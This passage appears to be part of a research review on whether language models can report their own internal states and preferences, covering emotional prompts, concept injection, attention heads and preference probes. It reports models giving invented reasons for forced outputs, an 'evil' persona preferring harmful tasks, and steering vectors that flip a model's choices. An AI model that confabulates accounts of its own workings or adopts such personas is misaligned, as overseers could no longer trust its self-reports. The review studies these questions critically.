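| BIG-Bench, machine-written prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The headline figures correspond to the last column. For BIG-Bench, the relative gains there are 17 and 213 per cent, which average 115. Most of that comes from machine-written prompts that barely beat guessing to begin with. Choosing the best of 11 sentences after seeing the results would also raise the score if the sentences did nothing, because scores vary by chance. A typical sentence added 0.3 to 2.8 points. (In a separate test, people rated GPT-4's open-ended answers about 11 per cent higher when the prompt included one of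 the sentences.)

Some of the sentences aren't purely emotional. One asks for a confidence score between 0 and 1, and another asks for both a score and an explanation of the model's decision. Li and colleagues didn't compare the sentences with neutral ones of the same length.

The paper presents a picture of "input attention" in which words like "confidence" and "success" stand out, but this picture can't explain why emotional sentences help. It shows the size of gradients, not attention weights, so it doesn't show that any head attended to these words. It also comes from a task of judging whether a film review is positive or negative, where the word "success" could affect the verdict for obvious reasons. And Flan-T5-Large, the model used for the picture, did worse on the simple tasks with the average emotional sentence (22.9 per cent) than without one (25.3 per cent).

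In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B passages with different emotional tones and asked factual questions about them. Without special training, the model answered 48 per cent of questions correctly for neutral passages, 36 per cent for happy ones and 31 per cent for angry ones. They also measured the attention weights for each passage and summarised how far attention reached, how evenly it spread and how much it changed between layers. Attention reached furthest in excited passages and stayed closer in sad and surprised ones.

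These summaries predicted a passage's emotion with 86 per cent accuracy. They also helped to predict whether the model would answer correctly, with a score of 0.75 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best single predictor was how narrowly attention from the answer's words was concentrated on other tokens.

The correlations don't show that emotion caused the differences in attention or accuracy. People wrote the passages, and a sad passage may also differ from an excited one in sentence length, topic or how hard the answer is to find. Any of these could change both attention and accuracy. Easier passages might also lead to both more concentrated attention and more correct answers. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to rewrite the same passage in several tones, keep the answer in the same place, and then alter the attention itself.

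The measurements also don't show whether emotional words draw attention. They show how attention spreads over a passage, but don't compare the weight on "heartbroken" with the weight on a neutral word in the same position.

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether putting a short emotional sentence before a question affected the answer. Across six emotions and six benchmarks, accuracy usually changed very little. On school mathematics problems, no emotion changed the accuracy of DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 or Qwen3 by more than half a percentage point. The largest change in a fourth model, GPT-OSS, was a loss of 1.8 points after an angry sentence. On medical questions, "I am extremely angry" had only slightly more effect than "I am angry".

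The effects were larger on questions about social situations, but their direction varied by model. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, which gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion for every question. They take this as evidence that emotional wording carries a weak but usable signal. Training the same network to choose among six neutral sentences would be a useful comparison, because any variation in wording might help with some questions.

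Rewriting the mathematics problems in an emotional style lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, more than adding a sentence did. But rewriting can also make a problem less clear, and without a neutral rewrite for comparison, one can't attribute the loss to emotion.

The evidence that models represent emotional meaning internally is better. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports that changing an outcome from good to bad while keeping the topic the same reverses the model's internal response, so the response doesn't track only the topic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and used no explicit emotion words. They asked Llama-3.2-3B to respond with a particular emotion, then turned off the heads that contributed most to its internal representation of that emotion. Most of the effect came from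 the first few heads turned off in each layer. These heads help the model express an emotion, but the experiment doesn't test whether emotional words in a prompt receive more attention.

### Separating content from position, repetition and length

Adding a sentence to a prompt lengthens the prompt, shifts the position of every later token, and gives the new tokens a share of each head's attention. If the output changes, researchers need a separate comparison for each of these effects before they can attribute the change to the sentence's meaning.

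| Possible cause | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Length | A neutral sentence with the same number of tokens |
| Position | The same sentence at the start, in the middle and at the end |
| Repetition | A synonym or description that shares no token with the tracked output |
| Topic | A sentence on the same topic with the opposite meaning |

Zhao and colleagues controlled for position. On the mathematics problems, it made little difference whether the emotional sentence came before, within or after the question. Their baseline has no added sentence, so they didn't control for length. The missing control matters less when the total effect is close to zero, although effects of emotion and length could cancel out. It matters much more for EmotionPrompt, which reports a gain.

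Entrainment by random words shows that repetition alone can strongly affect a model's output. If a prompt praises tea and the model then recommends tea, the word's presence in the prompt could be enough to explain the recommendation. A prompt that criticises tea and uses the word equally often is therefore a better baseline than one that doesn't mention tea.

Liu and Chu asked models survey questions, such as how important family is, and then asked again after adding someone's opinion on a different question. When a model had originally given a supportive answer, it stayed supportive 82 per cent of the time after an unrelated supportive opinion and 73 per cent of the time after an unrelated opposing one. Answers changed 18 per cent of the time after a supportive opinion and 27 per cent after an opposing one, so only about 9 percentage points depend on which side the added opinion took. The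 gap was again about 9 points when the original answer was an opposing one.

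## When a model reports a pull, what is it reporting?

During a "meditation" session for AI agents, Claude had to repeat the phrase "wanting to finish" word for word. It then wrote that it had "felt a pull toward varying the repetitions", and the user asked what that could mean for a transformer. In an undated excerpt from the session, *on the word "pull"*, Claude answered that the word referred to a tendency in its next-token probabilities. It reasoned that people seldom write the same thing three times in a row, so training should favour alternatives such as "ready to close", and the instruction to repeat had to outweigh that tendency.

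Nobody checked the model's next-token probabilities. The excerpt doesn't identify the version of Claude, and the original remark appears only as Claude quotes it. The explanation is also doubtful. A model predicts the next token from everything before it, so the prediction depends on what usually follows an instruction to repeat and a phrase that has already appeared, rather than on how often people repeat themselves in general. Induction heads and contextual entrainment both favour another repetition, so the stronger tendency may well have been to repeat. Training Claude as an assistant could have had the opposite effect, and only the logits would show which tendency was stronger.

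A report like Claude's could track at least four things:

| What the report could track | What would be true in this case | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Some heads attended heavily to particular words | Change the attention pattern and ask again |
| Output probabilities | After "wanting", alternatives to "to" had a substantial probability | Read the probabilities, then change them and ask again |
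| An internal feature | A feature for variation, or for a conflict with the instruction, was active | Suppress the feature and ask again |
| How people write about themselves | Possibly none of the above | Show the transcript to another model and ask what it would report |

Claude chose the second, which doesn't match any of the three senses of "pull" set out at the start because it concerns competition between possible next words rather than a word in the input. Claude also conceded that its report was "self-generated evidence", more text from the process it was describing. Its explanation was also self-generated, and anyone who knows how language models work could have written it without access to Claude's internal state.

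The first two possibilities are harder than they look because the model does not store its attention weights or output probabilities. Both leave traces in the residual stream that later positions can attend to. When Claude wrote the remark, it would have had to reconstruct the values for the repetitions from these traces or guess them from the text.

### Putting a known state into the model

Nobody can check Claude's remark against the state it describes, because nobody recorded that state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first published in 2025) avoids this problem by creating the state. Lindsey adds a vector for a known concept to Claude's residual stream, a method called concept injection, and then asks Claude whether it notices anything.

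Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The causal link must be internal, which excludes reports that the model infers from its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate a model until it is about to write "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" without having represented any state as its own.

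Lindsey made a vector for "bread" by recording the residual stream just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey explained that researchers can inject thoughts and asked whether Claude detected one. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. The prompt was the same on every trial, so Claude couldn't tell from the text whether Lindsey had added the vector.

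Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine released models tested. These are the main results for Opus 4.1:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept injected at the best layer and strength | Detected and named in about 20 per cent of trials |
| Nothing injected | 0 false reports in 100 trials |
| Random vector injected, at a greater strength | 9 reports in 100 trials |
| Concept injected, with an invitation to discuss any concept if nothing was detected | Detected in 18 per cent of 50 trials |
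| Concept injected before unrelated questions normally answered "no" | No increase in "yes" answers |
| Concept injected, but Claude asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual | 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection |

The unrelated questions test whether the vectors simply make Claude more likely to say yes. The invitation tests whether a vector for "bread" makes Claude more likely to claim it detects a thought because the claim gives it a chance to mention bread. Neither possibility explains the result. But the 20 per cent figure is for the best layer and strength, and even the best models failed on most trials.

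The last condition is the closest to ordinary conversation, because the prompt doesn't explain the experiment. Claude answered yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent with one. A yes was only about twice as likely with an injection, so by itself it is weak evidence that one occurred.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the meditation case, because it concerns something the model has already written. Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector before the forced reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply had no such effect. So Claude's answer depended partly on internal activity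 from before the word appeared, but the reason it gave was invented.

Lindsey suggests that concordance heads, like those that check whether bananas are yellow, could perform this comparison. The query would represent the word that appeared, and the key would represent the word the model had been about to produce. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, a model could detect a mismatch between the two words, and a remark about a pull towards other wording could in principle come from that.

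An internal state can also be present without affecting the output. Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word's representation was stronger when models were told to think about it, but it was above its usual level in both cases. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. A report that tracked this representation would therefore differ from one that tracked output probabilities.

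Only Claude's detection of an injected thought and its naming of the concept have been checked against what was injected. Claude sometimes added that the thought felt overly intense, or described an emotional reaction to it. Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments. The word "felt" in Claude's remark about repetition may be one too.

### Gate heads and router heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) traced how some smaller models turn an internal change into a report in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Their prompt contained ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept vector at one of these tokens or at none, and the model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". They read the answer from the logits at the first output position, so the model could not draw on text it had already written, and no judge had to interpret a reply.

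Much of this behaviour depends on two small groups of attention heads. Each model has only one or two router heads, which help select the position it names. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the token just after the altered one, so earlier heads have presumably copied information about the change to that token. Gate heads are in earlier layers and influence whether the model names any position. Zou and colleagues searched for the set of 32 heads, about 3 or 4 per cent of each model's total, that together had the largest effect.

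They tested these roles by copying head outputs from one run into another. Putting gate outputs from an injected run into a clean one made the model report a change more often. Putting clean gate outputs into an injected run suppressed reports, even when the router heads still carried the location. In a third test, they combined gate outputs from an injection at one token with router outputs from an injection at another.

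| Percentage of trials, averaged over six sets of labels | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the altered token | 54 | 44 | 66 |
| Answers "none" when nothing was injected | 89 | 63 | 88 |
| Conflict test: names the router heads' token | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| Conflict test: names the gate heads' token | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Random guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10 per cent of the time. The first row makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary test. Performance also depends heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama reported a change in 87 per cent of the runs that had none.

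Some concepts are easier to locate than others. For the easier concepts, the main change in the keys that the gate heads read was 8 to 22 per cent larger, but the queries responded to it 20 to 80 per cent more strongly. Whether the model reports a change therefore depends a good deal on whether the change lies in a direction that these heads respond to, and less on the size of the disturbance.

In this experiment, attention produces the model's report, but the question is about a change to the residual stream. Nobody asked the models how much weight a head gave to a token, and nothing in the results suggests that they could have answered. In one test, Zou and colleagues injected a vector at one token and forced the router heads to attend next to another. Averaged over the sets of labels, the models' most common answer was the second token, where nothing had been injected, although the effect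 was weaker in Gemma. If the models could detect a problem in their own attention, they might have corrected for it.

### Is it introspection or a guess from the text?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) argues that the evidence for introspection falls short in two ways. First, a report that draws on private information should be impossible to produce from the input alone, and some well-known experiments fail this requirement. In one, researchers labeled sentences according to a model's internal activity, gave the model some of the labeled sentences, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but simple classifiers given only the input embeddings, before the model had processed them, did at least as well.

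In another experiment, models had to report how strongly they held to a stored fact that the prompt contradicted, such as Paris being the capital of France when the prompt favoured Rome. Llama-3-70B predicted which of three categories its belief in the stored answer fell into, and was right 46 per cent of the time. A classifier given only the embeddings of "Paris" and "Rome", and so no information about the conflict, was right 49 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on something as simple as how common each name is. The models may have relied on the same cue.

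This objection applies fully to Claude's remark about repetition. The transcript contained an instruction to repeat a phrase, the repetitions, and a request to notice an internal state. From these, a person who had never heard of logits could have guessed that the writer would report an urge to vary the words.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text stays the same, so Singh and colleagues raise a different objection. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are always true together. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector got too long would pass the test without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they use the prompt to tell the model it is obsessed with a concept, without directly altering its activations.

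Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false reports on ordinary trials and a fair number of correct ones on injection trials. Both also classified many gaslight trials as injections. That test could have been unfair, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened, so the researchers added a third answer for manipulation through the prompt. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed the three-way test.

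Singh and colleagues couldn't test the versions of Claude that Lindsey had used, and they don't conclude that models lack introspection. But their result changes what a positive report can mean, because the models they tested were sensitive to an internal disturbance but couldn't distinguish one caused by an injection from one caused by the prompt. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is still a form of introspective access if the report depends on the change and isn't a direct translation of it. The disagreement is partly over the word "introspection". On either view, a model that has detected only that something is unusual has no basis for reporting what is "pulling" it, or where.

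### A copy that sees only the text

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) found that eight open models could not detect changes to their own computation. The test used questions from ordinary benchmarks. It altered the models' computation, for example by zeroing, rescaling or adding noise to parts of the network's activity, and asked them whether anything had changed.

Ferrara compared the answers with three baselines. The first was sham runs, which used the same questions but left the model unaltered, to catch models that always claim to notice something. The second was random disturbances that ideally had the same effect on the output as the real ones, to catch models that notice only general damage. The third was an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the visible text. If the copy can answer the questions as well as the altered model, a reader could have inferred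 everything in the altered model's answers from that text.

In 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, the models' reports distinguished the two with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ferrara puts any advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. The information was still present inside the models. A linear classifier detected the alterations from the activations of two models with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to report such changes was right in all 200 test cases.

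The very tight bound is weaker evidence than it looks, because ordinary Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every usable trial. A model that never varies its answer scores exactly 0.5, however much it has registered. Its stated confidence was lower after real alterations than after sham ones, and distinguished the two with a score of 0.647, so some of the signal reached the output without affecting the answer. The text-only comparison was also weaker than planned. Ferrara's design calls for three observers, including a stronger model and a classifier trained on the outputs, but the experiment used only an untrained copy of the same model. This matters little for a null result, since the altered models didn't beat even that copy.

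The test also differs from Lindsey's because it zeroes or rescales part of a network instead of injecting a concept. This difference could matter, because Zou and colleagues found that models are far worse at locating random vectors than concept vectors.

A follow-up from November 2026 examined the gap between what a classifier can find and what a model reports. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used OLMo 3, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout its training. The model read nine numbered sentences, one of which the researchers had altered internally, and had to say which. This avoids the bias towards "yes" that injections cause in some models. At one setting, with a vector four times as long as the typical activation, they got these results for the 32-billion-parameter version:

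| Stage of training | Linear classifier (per cent correct) | Model's own answer (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

The model therefore learned to use information that had been available almost from the start. Before training, the classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time, because the architecture alone passes traces of a disturbance on to later tokens. In networks with random weights and no question in the prompt, a classifier could still identify the altered sentence with above-chance accuracy 256 tokens later.

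The 89.6 per cent also depends on where the disturbance enters. When the researchers injected the same relative strength at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model answered correctly only 37.7 per cent of the time. So one poor result from an open model doesn't show that it can't report internal changes. This also limits what we can conclude from Ferrara's null result. But success is less remarkable when a simple classifier can easily find the answer. The task also doesn't offer "none" as an answer, so the model could succeed without detecting that anything had happened.

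Despite all of these objections, the experiments show that in some models, under some conditions, a report depends on an internal change that the text doesn't reveal. Lindsey's experiments with identical prompts show this for Claude, and interventions on individual heads show it for three open models. But the changes are artificial and often large, the prompts tell the model what to look for, and the models may detect little more than that something is unusual at a certain place. None of the experiments tests whether a model can report the relative probabilities of two phrases, which is what Claude claimed to be doing.

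### A thousand "pulls"

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, February 2026) appears to offer evidence from undisturbed models. It introduces the Pull Methodology, in which a "pull" is one numbered step of self-examination, not an attraction to an input. The prompt tells a model to write 1,000 pulls in a single reply, each time examining what happens when it processes the question "What are you?", and to invent words for whatever it finds.

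Dadfar counted certain groups of words in each reply, such as a "loop" group that includes "recursive" and "circular", and compared the counts with measurements of the model's activations. If the "loop" words describe the computation, they should be more common when the activations repeat. Dadfar measured this repetition by how well the size of the activation at one token predicts its size at the next. As a control, the models also wrote about subjects other than themselves that call for the same words, such as roller coasters for "loop".

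| Model and word group | Measurement | Correlation in 50 self-examinations | Correlation in 25 control texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, "loop" | Similarity in size from token to token | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, "surge" | Largest activation | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B, "mirror" | Slow oscillations in size | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B, "expand" | Slow oscillations in size | 0.58 | −0.14 |
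| Qwen 2.5-32B, "resonance" | Largest activation | 0.54 | 0.16 |

Dadfar also steered Llama by adding a vector associated with self-examination. In 70 pairs of steered and unsteered runs, the change in "shimmer" words correlated at 0.36 with the change in how much the activations varied. Dadfar concludes that such vocabulary can track a model's computation, except for "surge", which shows the same relation when the model writes about something else.

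The control for "loop" is too small to support that contrast. With 25 texts, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.35 to 0.44. The difference between 0.44 and 0.05 is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10), and neither is the difference for "resonance" (p ≈ 0.09). The differences for "mirror" and "expand" are much clearer (p ≈ 0.002 for each), so the Qwen evidence is stronger than the Llama evidence, which the paper presents first.

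The number of comparisons is another concern. Dadfar counts nine tests, all of which remain significant after a correction for multiple testing. But Dadfar also mentions pairings outside the nine that failed, such as "pulse" with slow oscillations, and nobody registered the list in advance. In a check on ten common words, including "the" and "question", 16 of 50 correlations were nominally significant, when chance would produce two or three. Most of the 16 involve a measurement that grows with text length, and Dadfar corrects the Qwen results for that.

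The result for "loop" has no such correction, because Dadfar uses raw word counts and regards length as a consequence of deeper self-examination. But the word "pull" correlates with the same measurement at 0.40, nearly as strongly as "loop" does. Since "pull" labels the steps, its count partly reflects how many steps the model wrote out. Runs with more numbered steps may simply be more repetitive in their text, and therefore in their activations.

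Repetitive text could also explain the better results. If a reply keeps repeating a phrase that contains "mirror", the count rises and the activations go through the same cycle each time. The correlation would then be real, but it would come from text that the model had written and could read, which Lindsey's third condition excludes. Researchers could test this by giving the finished text back to the model as someone else's writing and measuring the activations again. If the correlations remained, they would not come from self-examination.

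Dadfar's results on framing are more useful for interpreting a reported pull. Each run could end with a single word summarising what the model had found. In tests of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, all 34 final words after a neutral prompt were about experience, such as "presence". When the prompt described the model as just processing, 91 per cent of the 37 final words were mechanical, such as "process". In Llama, the wording of the prompt also changed the vocabulary about twice as much as steering did. The instructions in Claude's meditation session included a request to notice its state. On this evidence, such a request could account for much of the language in the reply.

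### Can a model report which words mattered?

The closest direct test of whether models can read their own attention weights is in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026). Tang, Kim and colleagues trained small language models to report internal quantities, including the attention weight that a particular head gives from one token to another. The model reads a text and then a question that names the head and the two tokens. A small added component turns the model's final activation into a number between 0 and 1.

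After ordinary training, the reports matched the real weights well on new text. Tang and colleagues then replaced the real weight with a random one, rescaling the others so they still added up to 1. The reports no longer matched in the later layers, except for tokens near the end of the text. The model had learned to infer the usual weight from the text without using the weight itself. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass, and they detected it only by replacing the weight.

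They reduced the problem by including such replacements in the training, so that a guess from the text would often be wrong. The reports then followed the altered weights much better, especially in the middle layers. The models can therefore report some of their attention weights, but only after special training. The test also covered only selected heads, since Tang and colleagues left out the half of each layer's heads that give the most attention to the first token. An attention sink leaves little variation to report. In parallel experiments on neurons, the ability didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

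Even a perfect report of this kind would cover only one head's weight, which doesn't show whether the token affected the output. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described by Lindsey and by Singh and colleagues, comes closer to measuring influence. The researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices that gave each attribute of the options a randomly chosen importance. The model could then report these importances fairly accurately without having seen its own choices. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes describe what drives its decisions, but the experiment tested general attributes, not particular words in a prompt. The model may also have been recalling something it learned in training instead of observing a decision as it happened.

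Researchers could test a model's reports about words by asking it, after it has answered a question, which words in the prompt mattered most. They would then check how well its list predicts the leave-one-out results, which measure how the answer changes when each word is removed. A second model that sees only the prompt and the answer would make its own list. If the second list predicts the results equally well, the first model's report adds nothing that couldn't be inferred from the prompt and answer.

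If the first model does better, the next step is to change a word's influence without changing the text. Researchers could do this by turning off the entrainment heads from Niu and colleagues' experiments, which almost removes the effect of a distracting word such as "Moscow". They would turn the heads off while the model answers the original question and back on when it reports which words mattered. The model should then rank "Moscow" lower if its report depends on the word's actual influence, but not if the report is a guess from the text.

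## Could attention patterns reveal what a model prefers?

Suppose a user asks a model to choose between writing a poem about tea and one about coffee. An attention plot shows heavy attention on "tea", and the model writes about tea. To conclude that the model prefers tea, we have to assume that the plot represents the whole model, that the attention made tea more likely, and that being more likely to write about something means preferring it. Each assumption fails in known cases, so an attention pattern can't establish a preference by itself.

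### Many heads, many weights

An attention weight belongs to one head at one position. In Mistral-7B, every token after "tea" has 1,024 attention weights on it, one per head. These weights can differ between heads, as they did between Haiku's concordance and discordance heads. Saying "the model attends to tea" therefore means picking some of these weights or averaging them.

Average attention weights can fail to show what a model is inclined to do. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention in a model told not to use a certain word. On the prompts that put the most pressure on the model to use it, the forbidden word got an average weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. If attention showed inclination, the weight should have been higher when the model failed. Some heads may have raised the word's probability while others lowered it, and a shift in the balance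 between them wouldn't show up in the average.

### Attention that makes a word less likely

One attention head in GPT-2 Small attends mainly to words that it then makes less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again, but the head attends back to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. For 85 per cent of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the model's vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression, it kept 77 per cent of its effect on predictions for ordinary web text.

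A large weight from this head is some evidence of the model's tendencies, because it usually means that earlier layers favoured the word. But the head then counteracts that tendency, and a reader needs to know both facts to interpret the weight in an attention plot.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed similar heads through training. Their prompts resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". At one stage early in training, Pythia-160M gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in only 32 per cent of such prompts. The head that would later do most to suppress the repeated name then gave the second "John" less than 1 per cent of its attention. As the model stopped favouring "John", that share rose to 85 per cent a thousand training steps later and 93 per cent by the end of training.

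To test whether the head helped to cause the change, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The early model had favoured the wrong name by an average of 0.75 logits, and with the new head it favoured the right one by 0.85. This closed only about a third of the gap between the early and final models, so other components also contribute.

A head can also make an answer less likely because the prompt contains a negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) took one head in Gemma 3-12B and replaced what it reads from the answer's tokens with what it reads there when the prompt has no negation. The original answer became about 14 per cent more likely. The effect is small, but it shows that what a head reads from an answer's tokens can make that answer less likely.

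Other large weights have no such use. Attention sinks take up weight where a head has little to contribute, so *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) measures them in a toy task at positions where no informed prediction is possible. The head that attends from a country's name to the one foreign city in a list gives its largest weight to the item that doesn't belong.

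Attention can raise a word's probability without the model preferring that word. "Paris" is almost certain after "The capital of France is", but we wouldn't normally call that a preference for Paris. The same goes for a random word that becomes more likely through contextual entrainment.

### Sirens and search in people

Psychologists distinguish attention that follows a person's goals from attention that a stimulus captures, and *Investigating attentional control sets* describes this distinction as well established. Someone who looks for a friend in a crowd directs their attention voluntarily. A siren captures people's attention whatever they are doing, even though few people like sirens.

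Experiments confirm that a stimulus can capture people's attention without their liking it. According to *Visual Selection*, a review, people's attention goes to a stimulus they have learned to associate with a reward, even if it is inconspicuous and irrelevant to the task and no longer predicts the reward. Their attention also goes to a stimulus they associate with electric shocks. Kim and Anderson (2023), in *On the Relationship between Value- and Threat-Driven Attentional Capture and Approach-Avoidance Biases*, trained people with both kinds of stimulus and then measured how they moved a joystick or a figure on a screen. Both kinds drew attention and made responses more vigorous in general, but people didn't find it easier to move towards the reward stimuli or away from the threat stimuli. Where these people attended therefore didn't show which stimuli they associated with reward and which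 with threat.

Attention in transformers partly resembles human attention. The query-independent part of an attention score resembles capture. The rest depends on what the model is processing, as goal-directed attention depends on what a person is doing. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that process images and text, and found that a transformer's attention changed with the task, as people's did, and changed more than another design's. However, the transformer's attention was a worse match than the other design's for where people looked, and the comparison between the two designs was not fully controlled.

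A query isn't a goal. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token has queries, but they don't represent anything the model is trying to achieve. Attention is also limited differently in people and transformers. A person who looks toward a siren has to look away from something else, but a transformer runs its heads in parallel, so a token that gets most of one head's attention need not take any from the others. Attention sinks fit the comparison with human attention worst, because they get a lot of attention but have little effect on what the model computes next.

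"Suppression" also means different things in the two fields. A person who avoids being distracted by a conspicuous object attends less to it, whereas GPT-2's copy-suppressing head attends more to the word that it makes less likely. Psychologists disagree about how people avoid the distraction. On one view, a goal-driven mechanism suppresses the object before it captures attention. Theeuwes (2023), in *The Attentional Capture Debate*, argues instead that people who search carefully, a small area at a time, ignore what lies outside that area. Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck (2023), in *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures*, reply that in many studies where the object did not capture attention, people processed the features of the display in too much detail for this to be the explanation.

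*From generative AI to the brain* (2025) suggests that stimulus-driven attention in the brain could be a more limited variant of self-attention. It argues that self-attention differs in a key way from the usual account of goal-directed attention, in which higher brain regions send signals that modulate sensory areas. It also points out that a transformer attends to a record of past states, so the process is partly working memory.

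### What would count as a preference?

A model's choices are better evidence of what it prefers. If a model prefers tea, it should still choose tea when the experimenter lists coffee first or words the question differently. Current models don't always pass such tests. In Liu and Chu's survey experiment, adding an opinion on a different question changed some answers. Khan and colleagues cautioned in 2025 that format also substantially shapes what such studies measure.

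A preference should also hold when the model has to give something up for it, such as by doing a longer or duller task to get tea. A model that picks tea when it gives up nothing may be breaking a tie. Keeling and colleagues (2024) examined a version of this in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* by telling the model that certain options come with pain or pleasure.

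Finally, researchers can look inside the model for something that predicts its choices and changes them when altered. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues did this with two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B (*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, 2026). They repeatedly had a model choose which of two tasks to complete, a method taken from Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). The 6,000 tasks ranged from mathematics problems to harmful requests. From these choices, they scored each task by how readily the model picked it over others.

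They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's score from the residual stream at the marker that ends the user's message. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, and its weights form a direction that they call the preference vector. On new tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual scores in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of the training, the correlations on that topic still averaged 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen. A probe trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents what a text is about, did worse.

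### How far the result depends on the persona

A language model can play many characters with different preferences. Gilg and colleagues compared Gemma's default Assistant persona with an "evil" one created with a prompt. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, supplied a reply that carried out each task, and applied the probe to each reply. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

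| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference vector scored the harmful tasks lower under the Assistant and higher under the evil persona, although it was trained only on the Assistant's choices. The encoder's score moved a long way in the same direction but never changed sign, which suggests that the content of the conversation doesn't fully explain the reversal. Under another prompt, which told the model to lie, the encoder's scores for true and false statements did reverse. The encoder therefore picks up some of the effect of a persona from the text alone.

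The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the residual stream at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's, for 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. At a strength of 6 per cent of the residual stream's usual length, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when the signs were reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The same vector also changed how often six other personas chose the favoured task, from about 5 to 95 per cent on average.

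The personas seem to share only part of their machinery for preferences. The evil persona's task scores correlate at −0.15 with the Assistant's, yet the Assistant's probe still predicts them at 0.24. That is a weak prediction, but better than one would expect if the probe tracked only the Assistant's preferences. Probes barely transferred between Qwen's Assistant and a sadistic persona created by further training. The researchers also found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas. A claim about what "the model" prefers should therefore specify which persona it describes.

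The experiment has other limits. Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, so the causal evidence comes from Gemma. Several different directions can predict the choices, so the preference vector isn't the only candidate. Randomising the order of the tasks removes position bias from the average scores, but doesn't show that the model makes the same choice in both orders. The model gave up only the other task when it chose one, so the experiment doesn't measure how much more it would give up.

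*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers a different kind of internal evidence, from Claude. Its method finds, for each word, a direction in the residual stream that tends to make the model say that word at some point. When researchers supplied the start of a reply that went against Claude's preferences, "BUT" was among the words that Claude's internal state made it more likely to say. This looks like a trace of conflict between the supplied text and what Claude would otherwise have written. The evidence doesn't rely on attention weights as a measure of inclination.

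### Could attention still carry the preference?

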